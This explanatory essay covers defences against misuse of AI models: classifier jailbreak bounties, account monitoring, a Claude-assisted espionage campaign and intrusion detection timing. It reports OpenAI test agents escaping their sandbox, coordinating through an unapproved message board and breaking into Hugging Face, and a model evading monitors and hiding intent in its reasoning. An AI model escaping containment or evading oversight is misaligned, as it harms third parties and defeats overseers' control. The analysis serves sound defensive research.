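A manipulated message to a language model can be as hard to recognise as a manipulated image if the defender has to judge it in isolation. But the company that provides the model also knows which account sent the message and what else that account has asked for. Here the provider is the defender, the model is the agent, and the attacker is a user who wants help the provider has decided to withhold, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past the safeguards.

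### The layers of a service

A chatbot's developer trains it to refuse requests such as how to make a nerve agent. In case it doesn't refuse, the provider also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that score messages and answers for signs of misuse and can block them immediately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can run several at once, each for a different kind of harm. Over the following days or weeks, automated tools and human investigators can review what the account has done. If they find misuse, the provider can switch off some of the account's tools, ask for proof of identity, or close the account.

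Providers also restrict who can use their most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

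A service can respond to an alarm without refusing the request. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told about the switch, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A false alarm that triggers this fallback does much less harm than one that shuts down a water plant, so the provider can tolerate more false alarms.

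### Tests of message classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such classifiers. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the developers train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier scores an answer while the protected model is writing it and can stop it partway.

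To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a field. A trick that works once is of limited use to a novice who wants to make a weapon, because the novice needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong.

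Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to have succeeded, but only because a software error delayed the fallback and let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had detected the attack.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the second version would have withstood the same testers.

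A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used human testers to compare four systems. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
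|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is the clearest result. A probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes anyway while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

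$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms only lead to another check, which users don't notice. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same arrangement and cites evidence that it keeps most of the larger classifier's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

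It is less certain that the newest system is harder to jailbreak. If it were as weak as the oldest, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for the newest system. Testers didn't find one for the third system in the bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

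Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. The 0.05% is an upper limit on false alarms because it includes any refusals of real misuse.

The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that determined attackers who adapt to the safeguards have beaten many defences that judge one message at a time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, so it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous.

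That margin inconveniences users with harmless requests. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", and the question triggered the switch to the weaker model. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions. In cybersecurity, however, it added a classifier in June 2026 that blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine programming.

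### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%, even though the classifier is no better. But an attacker with fifty accounts can make 20 attempts from each, which brings the chance back to about 63%.

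Real attempts are not independent. Some attackers may have no useful ideas, however often they try. If half of all attackers succeed with probability 0.002 per attempt and the other half never do, the average probability per attempt is still 0.001, but only 43% of attackers succeed within 1,000 attempts. Others learn from failure. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.001 and rises by another 0.001 after each failed attempt, 20 attempts give a 19% chance of success instead of 2%. A provider should therefore be careful about showing an attacker how close an attempt came to succeeding.

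In the independent case, an attacker needs about 50 accounts on average before one succeeds. If a new account costs $1 in money and effort, closing accounts adds about $50 to the cost of an attack. At $200 per account, it adds about $10,000. A service that detects misuse must therefore also make new accounts expensive, or the attacker will start again with another one. The cost of a new account corresponds to k, the attacker's loss from being caught, in the loud-or-quiet model from the grid section.

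The newest classifiers raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. At a rate of one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, an attacker making 20 attempts per account would need 9,900 accounts, although an estimate based on a single success is very rough. Once someone finds a jailbreak, however, it may work from any account until the provider fixes it, so the provider also needs to notice successful attacks quickly.

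Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose using this kind of estimate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer has testers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the result to model how many people that effort would deter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that the developer has to keep updating the estimate after release, because new evasion methods will appear and more people will try them.

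### What a new account costs in practice

Some attackers replace closed accounts easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. One virologist wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The biology classifier blocked the requests, and in May 2026 Anthropic closed the associated accounts. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities.

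The largest operations in the same report were attempts to copy Claude by training other models on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of running one of them through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and of switching to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first. At its peak, the campaign had nearly three million exchanges a day with Claude from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A jailbreaker who made 20 attempts from each of 5,000 accounts would make 100,000 attempts in total, enough for about a 40% chance of success at the rate measured for the newest classifiers.

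OpenAI has a similar problem. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the company acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns. With so many accounts involved each week, losing one doesn't seem to deter the people behind the campaigns much.

Providers try to connect accounts to each other instead of closing them one at a time. Anthropic, for example, looks for signs that many accounts belong to the same organisation and then acts against all of them. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity and close the accounts of those who don't. These measures make mass registration harder, but some attackers steal access from legitimate customers. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

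There is some evidence that detection restricts what attackers can do even when it doesn't stop them. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, stopped trying to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In both cases, the attackers had fewer options, as expected from McMahan and colleagues' argument. The protection this provides depends on what attackers can do with the options that remain. The virology platform, for instance, began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

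### An espionage campaign

Account monitoring can also expose an attack in which no single message looks harmful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to break into computer networks. It lied about its purpose and divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone.

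Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type them. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, and informed the authorities and the affected organisations. By then, the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It had broken into a handful of them and stolen data from some of those.

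The investigation took ten days, which is fast by human standards but slower than the attack. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude took two to six hours to log in with stolen passwords, copy the data and sort it by value, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic doesn't give a starting date for the campaign, so we can't calculate how long it ran before anyone noticed.

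Closing the accounts ended the group's use of Claude, but it didn't remove the group from the networks it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had passed their access to those networks on to other teams. The warning gave the victims a reason to look for the intruders, but the victims still had to find and remove them.

The detection may have prevented many further intrusions, since most of the 30 targets had not been breached. Some of those attacks might have failed anyway, because Claude often exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that didn't work. In response, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began working on ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

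It is difficult to tell how many such campaigns providers miss. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count excludes any similar accounts that stayed open. Some investigations also begin outside the service. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described one that started with AI-generated posts on social media. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers two more campaigns, which OpenAI announced in October. One had probably already prompted comments from politicians in several countries, and the other had placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets since July 2025.

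### Privacy and wrongly closed accounts

To recognise a pattern across weeks of messages, a provider has to keep those messages and sometimes have people read them. The messages may describe a user's illness, legal dispute or unpublished invention. Governments can also ask for stored data, and Anthropic publishes reports on such requests twice a year.

A search for misuse can also expose many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to certain state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some business customers avoid this exposure by using a "zero data retention" service, which doesn't store their conversations, but the virology platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some data retention, so legitimate customers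 would lose some privacy because a few others misuse that access.

Account monitoring can also lead providers to close innocent users' accounts. Suppose that 0.05% of harmless exchanges cause a false alarm, and that a provider closes any account that reaches five alarms within 1,000 exchanges. If false alarms were independent, about one innocent user in 5,800 would lose an account, or more than 170 per million users with 1,000 exchanges each.

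In practice, some people would be affected more than others, because false alarms are not spread evenly. A novelist might never cause one, while a virologist or a security tester could easily cause five in a morning. The people who cause the most false alarms may also be the ones who find the service most useful. Human review before closing an account would catch some mistakes, as would a quick appeal or a temporary restriction instead of a permanent ban.

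Even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell what a user intends. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to design toxins that could have become either medicines or weapons. The biology classifier mostly let them continue, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to approved users. This form of verification works only as well as the provider's checks on who the users are.

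### Harm in a single answer

Monitoring an account helps most when an attack needs many messages. If one answer is enough to do serious harm, closing the account afterwards is too late. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software. Even if the jailbreak worked only once, the attacker could exploit the flaw wherever that software is installed.

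An account may also have too little history to judge. Anthropic investigated one that had been created shortly before use, from a randomly generated email address. More than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared it, so the reviewers couldn't treat its history as one person's behaviour. One customer took about an hour to have Claude draft a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, leaving little time for an investigation.

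For such requests, the provider has to rely on refusals, message classifiers and restrictions on access. Account monitoring can still limit how many times an attacker can try to get the answer, if the failed attempts are suspicious enough to notice.

### Models that no provider can watch

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run these open-weight models privately. No provider sees the messages, there is no account to close, and users can leave out the classifiers or retrain the model not to refuse.

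How far open models lag behind the best closed ones depends on the task. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so it did not lag on that task.

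Anthropic had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, because the US government had restricted Fable 5 in response to it. Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, open models still lag on the hardest attacks, where monitoring can protect a capability that attackers can't get elsewhere.

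That advantage may not last. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives no points for a capability that attackers can already get from other tools, so the same jailbreak scores lower as freely available models improve. Better open models also make monitoring closed ones less useful, because an attacker who fears losing an account can switch to an open model that does the job equally well.

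Copying campaigns could reduce the lag further, because a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire some of its skills without its safeguards. Account monitoring has a good chance of detecting these campaigns, since copying a model on this scale takes millions of exchanges. OpenAI also protects the internal reasoning that copiers most want. OKDIARIO reports that in OpenAI's own tests, one type of attack recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither account monitoring nor protecting the reasoning helps once a developer has published a capable model's weights, because users can keep their copies even if the developer withdraws the model.

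## Network intrusions and the time it takes to notice them

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, no provider can cut off access, so the organisation under attack has to notice the intrusion on its own network. Security teams assume that some intruders will get in, because a large company has thousands of accounts, machines and programs to secure, while an intruder may need only one stolen password or outdated program.

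Even careful organisations have security gaps they don't know about. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK's AISI tested AI agents on a copy of its own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model combined five steps to reach other users' data, at a computing cost of less than £150. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

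### A race between attacker and defender

The security writer Winn Schwartau set out a simple rule for this situation in his 1999 book *Time Based Security*. Protection holds if

$$P > D + R$$

where P is the time the attacker needs to do the harm, D is the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender needs to respond.

Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours. The defender detects it after six hours and takes another two to shut the intruder out, so the attack fails with 12 hours to spare. An attacker who works ten times faster finishes in two hours, and the same defender is six hours too late. To stop this attacker, the defender has to detect and respond in under two hours, or add enough obstacles that the attack would take a person more than 80 hours.

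In McMahan and colleagues' terms, the feasible attack set contains every attack that the detector misses or that finishes before the defender responds. A faster attacker therefore has more feasible attacks, even with the same methods.

Average times can make the defender look safer than it is. Suppose detection still takes six hours on average, but has the same chance of happening in each hour that the attack remains undetected. The 20-hour attack then finishes before the response about 5% of the time. An eight-hour attack, which would tie with the response if both took their average times, succeeds about 37% of the time.

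The rule also treats the harm as a single event at the end of the attack. A thief who copies files steadily does damage from the first hour, so a quicker response reduces the loss even if it comes too late to prevent the theft. D also depends on the attacker, who can work slowly to attract less attention. Working slowly lengthens both P and D, and if the damage stays below the alarm threshold, as in the water plant, D has no limit.

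### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for clients. According to its *M-Trends 2025* report, intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had been inside the network for a median of 11 days before the victim found out. In 2011, the median was 416 days.

Part of that fall has little to do with better detectors, because ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment. The median time to notice an intrusion was five days for victims who learned of it from the attacker, 10 days for organisations that found the intruder themselves, and 26 days for those told by another outsider, such as the police.

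Mandiant profits from concern about slow detection, and its cases are not a random sample. They exclude intruders whom a company removes by itself within an hour, which makes the median too high, and intruders whom nobody has found yet, which makes it too low. Some intrusions last for years. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

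An 11-day delay in detection is already far too long to stop a person whose attack takes 20 hours. Organisations like those in Mandiant's sample would therefore lose little to a faster attacker unless they first became much faster at detecting intrusions. Companies that can respond within hours have more to lose, because a faster attacker could finish before they respond.

### Attacks on undefended networks

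UK AISI has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how well AI models can carry out a long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

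AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10, according to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which quotes the institute's findings. With only ten attempts each, the difference between GPT-5.5's three successes and Mythos Preview's six could easily be chance, but no model had completed the first network before Mythos Preview.

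None of these networks had active defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The results show that the models can finish the attack, but not whether a defender would have noticed in time. They also measure steps completed for a given amount of computing instead of hours, so we can't use them directly in Schwartau's rule.

UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones is uncertain. In July 2026, AISI reported that its simulated networks still had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. It plans to add active defences, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no results from a defended version.

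### Adding AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender, a comparison that UK AISI has not yet published. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and the defender was either the same model or a smaller one that an organisation could run on its own computers. The defender had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring system, while the attacker had to discover everything for itself.

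The two most realistic networks came from a company that supplies training exercises to armed forces. One imitated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker started. The table shows how many machines the attacker took over completely.

| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
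| Technology company | None, first run | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None, second run | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | Smaller model | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None, first run | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | None, all runs together | about 48 h | all |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
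| Healthcare and government | Smaller model | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the technology company's network, the Opus defender roughly tripled the time the attacker needed but didn't stop the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also credit the defender with reducing the number of machines lost from 11 to 6. But the attacker also took over only six machines in the first undefended run, partly because some machines crashed, so the time is better evidence of the defender's effect than the number of machines lost.

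The attacker used the monitoring system to get through. The defender had changed the users' passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, whose logs contained the commands that set the users' new passwords. A monitoring system needs access to the whole network, so an intruder who controls it gains that access too.

The smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. The paper calls this ten times faster, but these times make it about six times faster. The smaller model still protected nothing, because its many helper agents worked on the wrong problems and one of them eventually locked the defender out of its own machine. In terms of Schwartau's rule, its detection time (D) was short, but its response time (R) had no end because it never completed a response.

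On the other network, the Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent six hours trying to get back in. This is the paper's best example of successful detection, but the attacker was conspicuous and set off more than 4,000 alerts before it was detected.

The smaller defender's result makes it harder to tell how much the detection mattered. That defender put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker took over nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. The attackers that faced a defender also had less than seven hours, while the one that didn't needed about 48 to take over everything. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended run, in which the attacker took over three machines in about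 four hours.

In separate tests on simpler networks, AI defenders stopped the attacker completely if they covered every machine. Without defenders, the attacker reached all the target files on a network of six machines, the first after 29 minutes. On a network of 30 machines, it reached 20 of the 30 target files, the first after 22 minutes. The defenders finished tightening security within 3 to 15 minutes, sooner than the attacker reached its first file in the undefended tests, so they didn't need to detect anything. A defender on a single machine achieved little, because the attacker used an equally vulnerable machine next to it.

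The defenders in these tests blocked so much traffic that every server on the larger network became unreachable. The score depends only on which files the attacker reached, so a defence can score perfectly even if it leaves customers unable to use a web server. As in the water plant, the fallback may have done as much harm as the attack.

The experiments show that an active defender can slow an AI attacker considerably. They don't show how much of this came from detection, because the defenders also improved passwords and firewalls. Each defended result on the two realistic networks comes from a single run. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied those networks.

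Other tests give some idea of how well AI attackers avoid detection. When UK AISI's agents explored the copy of its research platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive actions, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. Nobody had to respond to those alarms, so the exercise doesn't show whether the alarms would have come early enough for a response.

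Irregular, a security testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If evasion is improving more slowly than attack skills, better detection is a sensible investment. But the tests had just 22 tasks in three categories, so the evasion score depends on very few tasks. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), some frontier systems got past the security software on individual machines.

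### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part and coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

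| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI misses or fails to act on several warning signs |
| About 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research groups publish reports |

The agents worked much faster than the people who had to identify them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour. onyxdigital reports that they spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack ended. At the same rate, they could have taken another 27,000 actions in that week.

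Hugging Face shut the attacker out without knowing who it was. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was the source when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. But only OpenAI could have stopped the attack by switching off its agents, so an earlier alarm there would have been especially valuable.

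Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there was evidence weeks before the breach that the models had been exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warnings despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. A more sensitive detector would have achieved little if nobody acted on its alerts.

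*Synthetic APTs* (2026), which sets AI attackers against an AI defender, measures detection time up to the first alert, log entry or response. By that definition, a log entry that no one reads can count as detection. For Schwartau's rule, detection time has to include the time until someone understands the warning well enough to act.

Independent evidence about the early warnings is limited. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore doesn't cover what OpenAI could have noticed weeks earlier.

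The harm was small for such a deep intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets, whose names suggest they contained test problems and solutions. An attacker who wanted to steal or destroy as much as possible could have done far more harm in the same time.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that automated monitors now check everything OpenAI's Astra models do with tools, including their written reasoning, and page staff who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that lacked these safeguards. Paging staff should shorten R, but the effect on D is less certain. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers instructed it to, and revealed less of its intentions in its written reasoning than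 GPT-5.6 Sol did.

In a similar incident at UK AISI, on the morning of 28 July, monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. But onyxdigital dates the agents' unauthorised actions from 25 July, so some may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

### One true alarm in a hundred

It is easy to call a missed warning a mistake afterwards, when everyone knows which warning was real. Suppose a company's network has a million sessions, ten of them hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

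$$\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.001\times 999{,}990}\approx\frac{9.9}{1{,}010}\approx 1\%$$

The company gets about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones because attacks are rare. Catching every hostile session would add only 0.1 true alarms on average, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would remove 900 false ones.

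If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, one analyst working round the clock would need a week to check them all. The defender's total time includes the time an alarm waits to be checked, so an attack detected within seconds may still get no response for days.

Responding automatically removes the queue but turns every false alarm into an unnecessary response. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested this in simulated networks. When the alarms were perfect, a simple rule that reacted to each observed attack step did about as well as a trained AI agent. With 1% false alarms and 1% misses, both scores fell significantly. The attacker's strategy and starting point had no significant effect.

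*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared similar agents with human operators over 134 simulated attacks on a test network. One agent limited attack damage the most but had the highest defence costs. The human operators were best at avoiding false alerts, which kept their overall costs low. They would still struggle with a thousand alarms at once, so the defender needs to reduce the number of alarms before people see them.

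A second check can filter out false alarms. Suppose it lets through 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, about nine true alarms and ten false ones remain, so nearly half are real. In practice the mistakes often overlap, because a backup program that triggers one test may also trigger the other. If a fifth of the 1,000 false alarms get through, 200 remain and fewer than one alarm in 20 is real.

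Narrower permissions can help by reducing the number of sessions the detector has to check. Suppose the company restricts access to a customer database so that only 10,000 of the million sessions can reach it. If the intruders have to use one of those sessions, the company can apply the detector to those 10,000 alone, which leaves about ten false alarms instead of 1,000. The restriction may also slow the intruders down, which increases P. But employees lose time too if they have to request access for ordinary work.

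Companies can also plant decoys, such as a fake password file that no employee has any reason to open. Suppose 60% of intruders open a decoy, while legitimate users open one in only one of every 100,000 sessions. With ten intruders and a million harmless sessions, the decoys would raise six true alarms and ten false ones. The company would still need its other detector, because the decoys miss four intruders and an attacker who learns what they look like can avoid them all.

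Showing that a decoy's false-alarm rate is low enough takes a lot of testing. *AgentShield* (2026) uses decoys to detect when someone has taken control of an AI agent, and checks for false alarms on 97 ordinary tasks, each run five times. Even if none of those 485 runs caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%, or about 8,000 false alarms in a million sessions.
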